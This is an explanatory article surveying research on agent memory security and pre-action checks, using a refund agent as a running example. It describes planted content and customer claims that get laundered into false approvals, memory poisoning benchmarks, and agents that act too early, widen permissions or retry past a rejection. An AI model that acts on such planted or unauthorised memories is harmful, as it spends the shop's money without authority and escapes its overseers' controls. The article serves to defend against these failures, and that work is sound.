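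Requiring two approvals worked well in the test by Zhu and colleagues. One reviewer rejected 60% of the wrong lessons and the other 68%. Together they missed 12%, close to the roughly 13% (0.40 × 0.32) expected if their errors were independent. Reviewing models often share more errors than this, so the rules and tool responses may have helped.

On retail customer service tasks where at least one attempt had failed, the full method endorsed a mistake in 5% of the lessons it stored, compared with 22% when an agent reviewed its own work and 11% for the best competing method. However, the method attempts a task four times to produce one lesson. A shop could not issue the same real refund four times, so it would need a simulated copy of its systems.

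### Agreement on a mistake

Asking a model the same question several times reduces random errors, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently. Suppose ConsistencyGate's model rates each fact five times, always as 0 or 1, so that the gate stores a fact only if at least four ratings are favourable. If the model approves a false fact 20% of the time, the gate stores it less than 1% of the time, but if the model approves it 95% of the time, the gate stores it about 98% of the time.

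The results fit this. Raising the number of ratings from one to ten reduced wrong facts in memory only from 6.9% to 5.6% for one model, and made almost no difference for two others. This test used the invented documents and a looser threshold that varied with how full the memory was. Zhang and Li acknowledge that their model may keep approving a plausible error, and that consistency is only a stand-in for correctness.

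Five readings of the refund agent's midnight tracking status would likewise all support "in transit", for an average close to 1.

### When a store corrects itself

An agent's memory can recover from early errors, but it can also fill up with them. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a memory of ten records about one number for an invented company. In the main experiment, nine of the ten were false. At each of 150 steps, the model read eight records chosen at random, answered a question about the number, and added its answer to the memory, from which nothing was ever deleted.

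Of 220 runs with five models, 173 ended with a mostly false memory, 39 with a mostly true one and eight in between. Two runs of the same model diverged at the first step, after each had retrieved seven false records and one true one. The run that answered with the truth ended with 6.9% of its records false, while the run that repeated the falsehood ended with 99.4% false. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ended with a mostly false memory in all 20 of its runs.

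Let *f* be the share of false records, *n* the number of records, and γ(*f*) the probability that the model writes another falsehood. Each new record changes the false share by about

(γ(*f*) − *f*) / *n*.

The share of false records in memory falls on average if the model writes falsehoods at a rate below that share. If five of ten records are false and the model has a 30% chance of writing a falsehood next, the expected false share after that step is 5.3 out of 11, or about 48%. This average doesn't reliably predict how a single run will end. For four of the five models, the false share was expected to fall at the start, yet most of their runs ended with mostly false records.

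A model is more likely to correct itself when it already knows the answer, which it doesn't for a shop's orders. In a version of the experiment with real capital cities, models that read only false records repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the cities they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best.

How the agent searches its memory also affects the outcome. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with a search that ranks records by similarity, as many deployed agents do. When one record in ten was false at the start, 3% of runs ended with mostly false records, compared with 53% when the model read random records. When nine in ten were false at the start, all runs ended with mostly false records, compared with 93% when the model read random ones. Ranking tends to return the same records each time, so the memory stays close to how it began.

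A check that admits only records that agree with the majority already in memory can have a similar effect. When most records were true at the start, the check helped or made no difference for all five models. But when most were false, it rejected the corrections, and the memory ended up 99.3% false whichever model was writing to it.

Verified records help more when they are added early. Chen and colleagues added 15 true records over the 150 steps, again starting with a memory in which nine in ten records were false. The memory ended up mostly false in 20% of runs when the true records came first, 33% when they were evenly spread, 40% when they came last and 47% when none were added. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the ranking was the same in a larger experiment.

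The number of records already in memory explains much of this. Adding 15 true records to the original 10 cuts the false share from 90% to 36%, but adding them to 145 records that are also 90% false cuts it only to about 82%.

These experiments followed one fact in a memory that never deletes anything, so the percentages won't carry over to a real shop. Checking early will probably still have an advantage there, because later cases build on the first ones. If the shop's staff have time to check only 15 of the agent's refund cases against the courier's records and the payment ledger, they should check the first 15 the agent stores.

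## Where information came from and what it may authorise

Checking a stored record against the courier's data can show that the record is true, but not that its source had the right to permit a payment. A web page may list a courier's compensation rates correctly, and the refund agent can quote them to a customer, but the page has no right to decide how the shop spends its money. An agent therefore needs provenance, the record of where information came from and what it was derived from. It also needs a rule for authority, the right of a source to settle a fact or permit an action.

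What a piece of information may authorise depends on how the agent will use it. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar tool, which can establish that a time slot is free but not that the user wants to book it. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for memory that several agents share, requires a memory to have a trust score of 0.30 to support an answer and 0.85 to support a high-risk action. If any of the memory's sources is untrusted or revoked, the software blocks the high-risk action whatever the score.

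### How a customer's claim becomes an approval

Suppose the customer writes that a manager has approved her refund. The agent takes notes and saves a summary of the conversation, and another session handles the payment the next day.

| Step | Text | What still shows where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | "Your manager approved my $120 refund on the phone" | It arrived in the customer's chat |
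| Agent's notes | "Customer says manager approved $120 refund" | The words "customer says" |
| Summary | "Manager approved $120 refund, order 5512" | Nothing in the text |
| Memory | "Approval: order 5512, $120, manager" | Only that the agent saved it |
| Next day's task | The memory tool returns the approval | It looks like a reading from the shop's own system |

The summary leaves out two words, and the memory then stores the claim with the same fields as a real approval. The February note named a different order, but this memory has the right order number and amount, so comparing those fields would not reveal that it is only a claim. Even if the claim is true, the agent would have paid based only on the customer's word.

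The customer could have planted the approval deliberately by inventing the call, or produced the same record by accident after mistaking "I'll look into it" for approval. The two cases need separate tests, because an attacker can adapt and try again, while accidents arise from ordinary messages at a rate that depends on the software.

### Authority lost by accident

Zhan and colleagues measured how often summarising removes the limits on a claim. They wrote 350 pairs of histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, but in one the user states it, and in the other it comes from a source that cannot authorise the later action, such as a third party's report. They tested seven models, each with the same seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most of them adapted from existing memory systems.

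In 48 of the 49 combinations, some stored memories implied more authority than their source had. The exception stored none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the models stored 26.0% of these claims, and about two thirds of those were stored without their limits. When models then acted on memories without a source, they took the unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases.

Better instructions help. When the prompt required models to keep the claim, 55.8% of the claims gained authority. When it also told them to keep who said it, any uncertainty and any endorsement, the figure fell to 9.9%, and the models stored about as many claims as before. Telling the refund agent never to drop "customer says" is worth doing, but at that rate about one claim in ten would still gain authority.

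Permissions that change over time are harder to preserve. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, study false permissions that arise in a system's own memory without any attacker. In their benchmark, one model (the writer) maintains a memory of an organisation's messages, and another (the executor) later acts on that memory without seeing the messages. A hidden ledger determines what was really permitted.

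In one case, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, a purchasing record lists the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. The writer adds refreshments to the stored permission, and the executor places a $6,000 order for them. The record may describe the caterer accurately, but it is not a valid basis for widening a permission.

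The results depended on how the writer updated the memory. These are averages over purchasing, cybersecurity and finance tasks:

| Form of memory and method of updating | Unauthorised requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, written from the full history | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Free text, one update at a time | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured records, written from the full history | 0.8% | 95.9% |
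| Structured records, one update at a time | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Structured records, rebuilt from the full history every three updates | 4.3% | 96.0% |

Let *F* be the event that memory wrongly shows a request as permitted, and *G* the event that the executor carries it out. For an unauthorised request, the probability of both is

P(*F* and *G*) = P(*F*) × P(*G* | *F*).

With structured records updated one at a time, P(*F*) reached 45.4%, and P(*G* | *F*) was 99.0%. Protection therefore has to come almost entirely from lowering P(*F*). When Cerruti and colleagues replaced the faulty memories with correct ones, the executor took the unauthorised action in only 1 of 390 trials. Changing the executor made a difference of less than one percentage point.

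False permissions arose when writers treated a remark as a change of permission, or when they failed to save a genuine change, such as a withdrawal, and the old permission stayed in force. In a controlled test of the first error, false permissions formed for 0.5% of unauthorised requests when an outdated permission was not repeated in the history, and for 17.5% when it was repeated twice. The agent's own log also misled writers. After three rounds of adding the log to the history, they had created 171 permission records that cited only the log, compared with 4 in a control. Most came from an escalation, a refusal or an order that the writer had read as a grant.

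The remedies also had drawbacks. One filter kept a permission only if every source it cited had the right to grant it. This cut unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate actions fell from 93.1% to 53.2% because the filter also deleted valid permissions that cited a colleague without that right. It still kept records that cited the right approver but misstated what she had approved. An instruction to record only permissions from authorised approvers helped in purchasing and finance, but in cybersecurity it raised unauthorised actions from 10.5% to 20.4%, because writers produced more malformed updates and the software then kept the old memory.

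Rebuilding from the full history avoided these losses but used up to three times as many input tokens. The timing of the rebuild also mattered. In a small purchasing test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading message, but 48.1% when two more updates followed the rebuild. The cases are synthetic, so the rates may differ in a real company.

### Planted content, from storage to repair

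An attacker who controls something the agent reads can try to get false content into its memory and leave it there for a later task. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MEMSECBENCH*, follow such content through 310 cases in office work, daily life, and code and science. They ran every case on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, and sorted the cases by what goes wrong:

| Category of failure | How it might look in the shop |
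|---|---|
| Provenance or authority | A customer's claim counts as a manager's approval |
| Scope or condition | An approval for one order covers every order |
| Temporal validity | A holiday refund rule still applies in March |
| Semantic association | An approval for one customer attaches to another with a similar name |
| Memory composition | A summary merges two harmless notes into a rule nobody made |
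| Action binding | A remembered card number goes into a payment unchecked |
| Persistence or update | A deleted rule survives, or its deletion removes valid rules too |

Each case has three stages. First, the agent meets the planted content during a task and may store it. Next, from a copy of that memory, it does an ordinary task that never mentions the content. From another copy, it reviews its memory for anything unsafe. Seven checkpoints record how far the content gets:

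| Checkpoint | Average rate |
|---|---|
| Memory accepts a write | 91.1% of all cases |
| The planted meaning is in memory | 84.2% |
| The later task retrieves it | 76.1% |
| The agent adopts it | 53.7% |
| It has the intended effect outside the agent | 50.3% |
| The review removes it | 86.3% of cases where it was stored |
| All required harmless memories survive the review | 62.5% of those cases |

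Storage and retrieval filtered out little of the planted content. The largest drop came when the agent had to decide whether to use what it had retrieved. Repair usually removed the planted content, but only 56.1% of repairs did so without damaging the rest of the memory. For example, a shop that checked only whether the false approval was gone would miss the loss of a valid rule about fragile parcels.

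The 84.2% comes from tests that start once the content has reached the agent, so it doesn't measure the chance that a random web page ends up in an agent's memory. In the example case that Chen and colleagues print in full, the task also includes an instruction to save the planted exception. A model judged six of the seven checkpoints and agreed with two human annotators on about 91% of labels.

No memory system was safest in every setup. With the agent program OpenClaw and the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, switching from plain files to a system called A-MEM reduced the rate of successful attacks only from 59.0% to 56.5%, but raised the rate of successful repairs from 46.3% to 87.6%. With the same model and another agent program, Hermes, the same switch lowered the repair rate from 37.1% to 21.2%.

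### Labels that follow the data

Software can track where data came from so that the model doesn't have to. In information-flow control, each piece of data carries a label, derived data inherits a label from its inputs, and code checks the labels before a tool runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents in a design called FIDES. Its labels record who may receive the data (confidentiality) and whether the data comes from a trusted source (integrity).

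Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, use the same two parts. When a value depends on two inputs with labels (*c*₁, *i*₁) and (*c*₂, *i*₂), its label is

(max(*c*₁, *c*₂), min(*i*₁, *i*₂)),

where private ranks above public and trusted above untrusted. The result is as secret as the more secret input and only as trusted as the less trusted one.

Take the plan "If the message shows a manager's approval, refund the amount in the order record". The order record is (private, trusted) and the customer's message is (private, untrusted). The payment tool accepts private data but requires trusted inputs. Every argument in the call comes from the order record, so a check on the arguments alone would pass. SPA also counts the condition that the call depends on:

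(max(private, private), min(untrusted, trusted)) = (private, untrusted).

The call passes the confidentiality test but fails the integrity test, so SPA rejects the plan. If the condition instead reads the shop's own approval record, labelled (private, trusted), the combined label is (private, trusted) and the payment can go ahead.

FIDES and SPA treat the user's messages as trusted by default, which makes sense for an assistant working for its owner. But the refund agent's user is a customer, who can change her delivery address but not approve her own refund. The shop would have to change this default and use separate labels for customers and supervisors.

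The same rule protects summaries. In *ClawMMU* (2026), a memory derived from other information gets the lowest authority of any of its inputs, so a summary of the customer's message could never become an approval, however official its wording. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), the model writing the memory cannot edit its authority label. Only an event on the platform can raise it, which for the shop could be a supervisor pressing a button. Labels must also remain after the task ends. According to *MemLineage* (2026), FIDES erases them when a planning run ends, so MemLineage attaches them to the stored entries.

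### A plan fixed before the agent reads

Labels spread quickly because everything a model writes after reading a single untrusted email may depend on that email. A strict rule would then block every consequential action.

FIDES hides untrusted tool results from the model that plans. The planner gets only a variable's name, which it can pass to another tool. A second model, which has no tools, reads the contents and returns an answer in a set format. If a user asks the agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, the planner picks the recipient without reading the emails, and the second model writes the summary. A malicious email could spoil the summary but not change who receives it.

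CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, fixes the whole plan before reading any untrusted data. As Girrens and Wang describe it, one model turns the user's request into a program, and a second model reads the untrusted data but cannot alter the program. A fixed plan can still contain a bad value, such as a thief's account number on an invoice the user asked to pay. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy on which origins it accepts. These policies can express more than a two-part label, but the protection depends on someone writing each one correctly.

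FIDES also lets a policy accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text, since one bit is too small to carry a malicious instruction. That works for sorting messages into complaints and questions, but it would fail for the refund because the customer would control the answer to "Did a manager approve this?"

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The completion rates below are averages over the benchmark's four settings, and the attack counts leave out cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored.

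| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 84% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 50% | 0 |

Hiding untrusted data recovered some of the lost tasks. Using o1, a stronger reasoning model, widened FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks from 8 points to 16. FIDES still completed far fewer tasks than an agent with no protection.

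SPA, which combines a fixed plan with labels that persist in memory, had a similar loss of usefulness on the same benchmark. With the plan fixed but no label checks, attacks succeeded in 4 of 949 runs and the agent completed 53.0% of ordinary tasks. Adding label checks stopped those four attacks but cut task completion to 29.0%. This test gives a limited view of the labels' benefit because its attack mainly plants instructions, which a fixed plan already resists. Labels matter more when an attacker supplies a false account number, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their test does little to examine delayed attacks through memory.

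AgentDojo also favours defences that fix a plan in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark require this, and each includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. Defences that depend on an initial plan, including CaMeL, completed far fewer of these tasks.

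Labels can also prevent unauthorised actions with almost no effect on legitimate tasks. When Zhan and colleagues had software predict and store an authority label for each memory, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to 0.0%, while success on legitimate tasks went from 39.7% to 40.0%. The user had always stated the needed fact in those legitimate tasks, so the labels gave no grounds for blocking them. Many AgentDojo tasks, however, need facts from outside sources. The loss of success on legitimate tasks therefore seems to depend on how often they rely on untrusted data, and the shop could keep that loss low by treating the courier's live record as a trusted source for delivery status.

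### Confirming what leaves memory

A person can also raise the label on a particular value. *APPA* (2026) describes Prudentia, a successor to FIDES in which the agent chooses between endorsing untrusted data and asking for human approval. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system built around human confirmations of this kind.

FIDES and CaMeL mainly protect a single task, while PerMIT protects information that memory carries into later tasks. It treats only the user's typed input and confirmed values as trusted. Everything else stays in memory, and the agent gets a reference that it can use without seeing the content. A separate model without tools searches this material. Before any of it reaches the agent or a sensitive tool, a person or a model sees the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, then accepts or rejects the value. The agent can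 then revise its plan using the confirmed value, which CaMeL's fixed program doesn't allow.

Jiang and colleagues proved two properties of this design, and a proof checker verified them for the single-user version. First, every value that reaches a sensitive tool is one the user typed or somebody confirmed for that tool. Second, if two runs show the user the same things and receive the same decisions, the agent behaves the same way in both, even if the hidden content differs.

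PerMIT was tested with four models on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of attacks that lie dormant in memory. No attack succeeded when a model made the decisions at the gate. For two of the four agents, none succeeded even when the gate accepted everything, so their results are weak evidence of how good the decisions were. Up to 80% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent that searched its memory in the usual way.

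With three of the models, PerMIT also did more useful work than that unprotected agent, probably in part because it searches memory differently. With GPT-5.4, its score across seven abilities fell from 99 to 79.

A confirmation in PerMIT covers a value and a tool, but not the purpose, the time or the other values in the call. If a supervisor confirms "$120" for the payment tool, the agent may use "$120" again in a refund on another order. This resembles the problem with the February note. The shop could have the supervisor confirm the order, amount and card together as one single-use value. The shop would also have to make the supervisor the trusted user, because anything the customer typed would otherwise skip the gate.

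### Where the labels run out

A label stays with data only while the data passes through software that tracks labels. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) bases each label on the channel through which text arrives, never on its content, so a customer's chat message signed "the manager" is still labelled as a customer's. But if a staff member pasted that message into the order notes, it would arrive through a staff channel and get a staff label. The paper's guarantees all depend on the first label being right.

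In an experiment by Shen and colleagues, one agent took an unsafe action under a withdrawn rule and recorded its decision in a journal. A second agent that read the journal repeated the action in 42 of 62 runs, although it never retrieved the rule. Filtering what the second agent read reduced this to 13 runs. The safest default is to treat any unlabelled text as untrusted, but this would also block a real approval that somebody had pasted into the notes, until the supervisor entered it in the right place.

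Several of the banking tasks that FIDES failed ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and reading the file lowers the label on everything that follows. Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended, but a user who asked the agent to pay a bill still has an unpaid bill.

One option is to decide in advance which documents may direct the agent's actions. FIDES can label a document's integrity with the set of people who can edit it, and combining two documents combines their sets. A returns handbook that only managers can edit could therefore direct refunds, but a page that merges it with a courier's leaflet could not. A supervisor could confirm steps from any other document before the agent takes them.

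A trusted source can be wrong, and its label won't show the error. The shop's order lookup is authorised to supply the amount, so when it omits the $40 credit, the label calculation still gives (private, trusted) and the agent pays $120. A real supervisor may also approve the refund by mistake after reading the midnight tracking status. An untrusted source may be right, as when a neighbour correctly writes that the parcel is on the doorstep. Jiang and colleagues state that trust in PerMIT "denotes provenance and authorization, not factual correctness". Provenance can stop the customer's message from authorising a payment and the neighbour's message from cancelling one, but someone still has to check where the parcel is.

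## Checks before an action that cannot be undone

Before the refund agent calls the payment tool, the shop can easily fix the agent's mistakes by deleting a false note, rereading a delivery status or discarding a plan. Once the bank has moved $120, the shop can only ask for it back. A check after the payment can't recover the money, though it can prevent a second refund.

The shop can estimate which actions justify a check. Suppose a share *p* of proposed actions are wrong, the check flags a share *d* of the wrong ones and *f* of the right ones, and each alarm costs *c* to investigate. If an error that gets through costs *L*, the check pays for itself when

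*pdL* > *c*(*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In the earlier example, 3% of actions are wrong, and the check catches 60% of them with a 5% false alarm rate. If each alarm takes $2.50 of a supervisor's time, investigating alarms costs about 17 cents per action, and the check is worthwhile if an error costs more than about $9. A wrong refund can cost $120, while a wrong status email may only need a correction.

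Irreversible actions seem to be a small part of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls were irreversible, including emails to customers. A Claude model classified each call in isolation, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering. The share would be higher for an agent that issues refunds all day.

Agents often act before they have the evidence. *From Evidence to Action* tested ten combinations of model and agent software, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 131 tasks that each called for one action. In 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs where agents tried to act, they did so too early. When they had gathered the evidence first, nine of the ten combinations acted correctly at least 93% of the time. One combination judged 97.7% of proposed actions correctly when it only had to allow, block or defer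 them, but completed 32.1% of the single-action tasks. An agent can therefore judge actions well and still skip the lookup that would justify them, but code can make that lookup compulsory.

### A gate for the refund

The refund gate takes only the order number, the amount and the destination from the agent's request. It reads everything else itself, because the agent could otherwise supply the midnight tracking status as evidence.

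| Precondition | Required evidence | Not sufficient | Order 5512 at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order belongs to this customer | Order database, searched by her signed-in account | An order number in her message | Holds |
| Ten days have passed since dispatch | Order database and the gate's own clock | A date in the agent's notes | Holds |
| The parcel has not arrived | The courier's live record, read just before payment | The midnight copy or the agent's plan | Fails: delivered at ten |
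| The amount is the charge minus credits and refunds | All entries in the payment ledger | The order lookup | Fails: $80 at most, not $120 |
| The money goes to the original card | Payment ledger | A card number from memory | Holds |
| A supervisor has approved any refund above $100 | An unused approval for this order, amount and card | The February note or the customer's claim | Fails: no approval |
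| No other refund covers the same debt | Payment ledger, checked as part of the payment itself | An earlier reading of the ledger | Holds |

The gate allows the payment only if the condition in every row is met, and missing evidence counts as a failure. A request for $80 would not need approval, but the gate would still block it because the parcel has arrived. As with the condition guard for outdated data, the refusal should state the failed condition and its current value.

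A simpler kind of gate checks only the call. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* recommends that a gateway enforce rules, such as a maximum payment, before the call reaches the payment system. Developers can then change the limit without changing the tool. A $100 limit would stop the $120 refund, but it would allow an $80 refund for a parcel that had arrived.

### Fixed rules for permissive tools

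*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested fixed rules on the airline tasks in tau2-bench, where the tools accept any well-formed call. The cancellation tool, for example, will cancel a booking even if the fare rules forbid it, because those rules appear only in the agent's written instructions. With GPT-4o-mini, 78% of failures left the database wrong without any tool error.

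The researchers put four rules between the agent and the tools. Each rule reads the tool's name, the arguments and the current database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. No rule uses a language model. An audit compared the blocked calls with reference solutions:

| Rule blocks | Calls blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling an ineligible booking | 161 | 100% |
| Changing a record the agent has not read | 90 | 78% |
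| Baggage changes that break the allowance rules | 42 | 5% |
| Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 100% |

The rules raised task success from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. A repeat with 750 runs per condition gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that the agent solved on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. In the first test, 25 of the 31 additional successes came on tasks where a rule had blocked something. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test.

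The cancellation rule produced most of the gain, while 40 of the baggage rule's 42 blocks were wrong. A consistent rule can still be badly written, so the shop should test each rule on past refunds before using it to block new ones.

The rules were especially useful when a customer lied. In one task, where the user gives false information to get a cancellation, the agent acted correctly in all 16 runs with the rules and in at most one of 16 without them, because the cancellation rule is based on the database rather than on what the customer says. But blocking a bad action doesn't complete the task, and on another task the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

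On retail tasks, where the tools already enforce many of their own conditions, extra rules brought no measurable benefit. If the shop controls its payment tool, it can build the preconditions into the tool itself. Reddy and colleagues' software let a call through when a rule crashed, but the shop's payment gate should block any call it can't finish checking.

### Writing the rules

Every tool needs its own rules, and models can draft them cheaply. In *ActPlane* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.5 turned 607 written policies into rules that compiled, at $0.028 each, compared with roughly $11 for a software engineer. A rule that compiles is valid code, but it may not enforce its policy correctly.

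Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often drafted rules are unusable. A 26-billion-parameter model drafted rules from the airline and retail policies in tau2-bench. Ordinary code then checked the drafts against the list of tools and found structural defects in 37% of the 79 airline drafts and 13% of the 53 retail drafts. One draft required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, including the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have authenticated anyone. After repairs, merging and a vote among repeated drafts, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained.

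A rule can pass these checks and still contradict the policy. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the drafted rule blocked requests when a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rule on old transcripts, where it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that had succeeded. The replay needed no new test cases or model calls.

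Their gate accepts facts from tool results and the user's messages, but never from the agent's own statements, so the agent's note "Manager approved" would not satisfy it. The shop would need a stricter gate that also rejects the customer's messages as evidence of approval. The share of state-changing calls that broke a policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks.

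### From a stored note to a fact the agent may use

The refund gate reads live sources, but some facts exist only in memory, such as a customer's remark about where to leave parcels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, treat storing such a fact and relying on it as separate steps. Take the claim "parcel missing" on order 5512:

1. **Staging.** The agent saves the claim as a tentative record, with its source, its period of validity, who may read it and which records it came from.
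2. **Commit.** Software runs four checks, described below, and either accepts the record or sets it aside with a reason.
3. **Action gate.** Before an irreversible tool call, the software checks the state of memory and may block the call.
4. **Repair.** If somebody later withdraws the record, the software traces everything derived from it.

The commit checks run in this order:

- **Evidence:** the agent's stated confidence is at least 0.6, or the source's authority rating is at least 0.9.
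- **Validity:** the current time falls within the record's stated period.
- **Conflict:** the record must not lose to another record about the same thing. If a rival was committed after the agent's transaction began, the new record is too late. Otherwise the source with more authority wins, and a tie between different sources goes to a person. This check also rejects records that would expose private information.
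- **Dependencies:** none of the records it came from is awaiting withdrawal.

The midnight status could pass all four checks. The tracking tool may have a high authority rating, the stated period may run until the next midnight, and memory may hold no record of the delivery. The checks handle contradictions already in memory, but none of them involves contacting the courier. The evidence check can also be based only on the agent's own confidence.

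The action gate blocks an irreversible call while any tentative record that arrived after the transaction began is still waiting, even one of the agent's own. If the transaction is marked as having external effects, the gate also blocks the call when the agent's view of memory contains no "action-safe" record. Action-safe is the highest status a record can reach, and a record gets it only through a commit in a transaction marked this way.

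If the shop withdraws "parcel missing" after the payment, the repair depends on what was derived from it:

| Derived from "parcel missing" | Repair |
|---|---|
| The belief "refund due" | Withdraw it |
| A summary of the customer's case | Set it aside until the software can rebuild it from other sources |
| A reversible action, such as a hold on the order | Log that someone must reverse it |
| The $120 payment | Log it as an irreversible effect |

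The repair works only where the software recorded the link. The log entry does not recover the money, but the shop at least learns which payments to investigate.

### How MemTX performed

Li and colleagues found no existing benchmark for these failures, so they wrote their own. The main suite has 90 cases, of which 60 contain corrupted memory and 30 are ordinary tasks that the agent should complete. A harder suite of 56 cases has 40 traps, which combine several kinds of corruption, and 16 ordinary tasks. They compared MemTX with eight rivals: their own versions of five published systems, and three variants that each add one MemTX feature. A separate test fed the facts each system had accepted into 24 refund episodes and counted how often a wrong value led to an irreversible action. The table gives shares from 0 to 1, with the best rival's score in each test:

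| Model | Main suite: MemTX / best rival | Harder suite: MemTX / best rival | Harm: MemTX / best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.956 / 0.822 | 0.875 / 0.679 | 0 / 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.811 / 0.678 | 0.518 / 0.446 | 0 / 0.125 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.944 / 0.833 | 0.893 / 0.732 | 0 / 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.922 / 0.811 | 0.911 / 0.679 | 0 / 0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.756 / 0.778 | 0.929 / 0.768 | 0 / 0.25 |

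With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, MemTX and a variant of another system, Cordon, are statistically tied on the main suite. However, the Cordon variant caused harm in a quarter of the refund episodes, while MemTX caused none. Systems with similar task-completion scores can therefore differ in how often they mishandle money.

The suite favours MemTX, because the same team chose the failures, built the defence and reimplemented most of the rivals. The second blocking condition was inactive in the main runs because no transaction was marked as having external effects, so the results come from the commit checks, the repair and the weaker form of the gate. When the second condition was forced on for every transaction, MemTX solved 13 to 17 fewer of the 56 harder cases if the stored records had not yet reached action-safe status. If they had, it performed about as well as before on the four stronger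 models.

Even the strict condition can be met by any action-safe record, including one unrelated to the action. For example, a verified note about fragile parcels could satisfy it for a refund on order 5512. A gate that names each precondition doesn't have this gap.

All nine systems failed two kinds of case on at least one model. In one kind, which they failed every time on every model, an agent copied private content into a shared summary and then acted on it. MemTX blocks this if the agent declares the source, but GPT-5.5 copied the text without doing so. If software labelled the source automatically, the check would not depend on the agent declaring it.

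In the other, MemTX correctly rejected an outdated record as too late, but the agent tried again in a new transaction. The newer record already existed when that transaction began, so the outdated one no longer counted as late and could take precedence because of its source's authority. On three of the five models, no system stopped the outdated records in these cases. Judging lateness by when the agent observed the fact, rather than when the transaction began, might prevent this failure.

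### Holding actions until the task is complete

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) controls when an agent's actions take effect, whereas MemTX controls which facts the agent may rely on. Cordon makes changes to local files in a temporary copy and holds external actions, such as payments and messages, in an outbox. It records which tool results led to each change or action. At the end it checks everything together, then either applies the changes and releases the outbox or discards both.

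In the refund example, Cordon would hold the order update, the payment and the message to the customer. If the approval was missing, it could cancel all three, and the customer would never read "You have received your refund". But Cordon's published conditions cover secrets, untrusted inputs, permissions and recovery. A false "in transit" from a trusted tool would pass them, so the shop would still need its own check on the parcel.

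Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows, and an ordinary agent carried out the forbidden effect in all of them. Defences modelled on existing types stopped 14, noticed five too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. In one workflow, a routine-looking helper command added data to a file that controls remote access to the computer. Cordon ran the command in the temporary copy, found the change and discarded it. Because every workflow was risky, the test could not measure how often Cordon raises false alarms. On samples from two ordinary benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

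Cordon can undo only changes it has not yet released. In 15 trials, it discarded failed local changes in about four milliseconds, and the task could resume every time. It can't reverse a payment after releasing it, and any step that needs the bank's reference number has to wait until after the release. Cordon also doesn't protect against the effects of tools it can't observe.

### What an approver needs to see

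Requiring a person to approve each action is also a check, but it may be an unreliable one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

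An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so having them review everything it allowed would have raised the total to 89.6%. The testers' own files were not at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts. The study also doesn't show how many safe commands the automated check would have blocked.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Plans may need changing more often, but the difference suggests that people still exercise judgement when they have something substantial to review.

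*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved everything automatically. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviews because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information.

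Better information helps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers each make 12 approval decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

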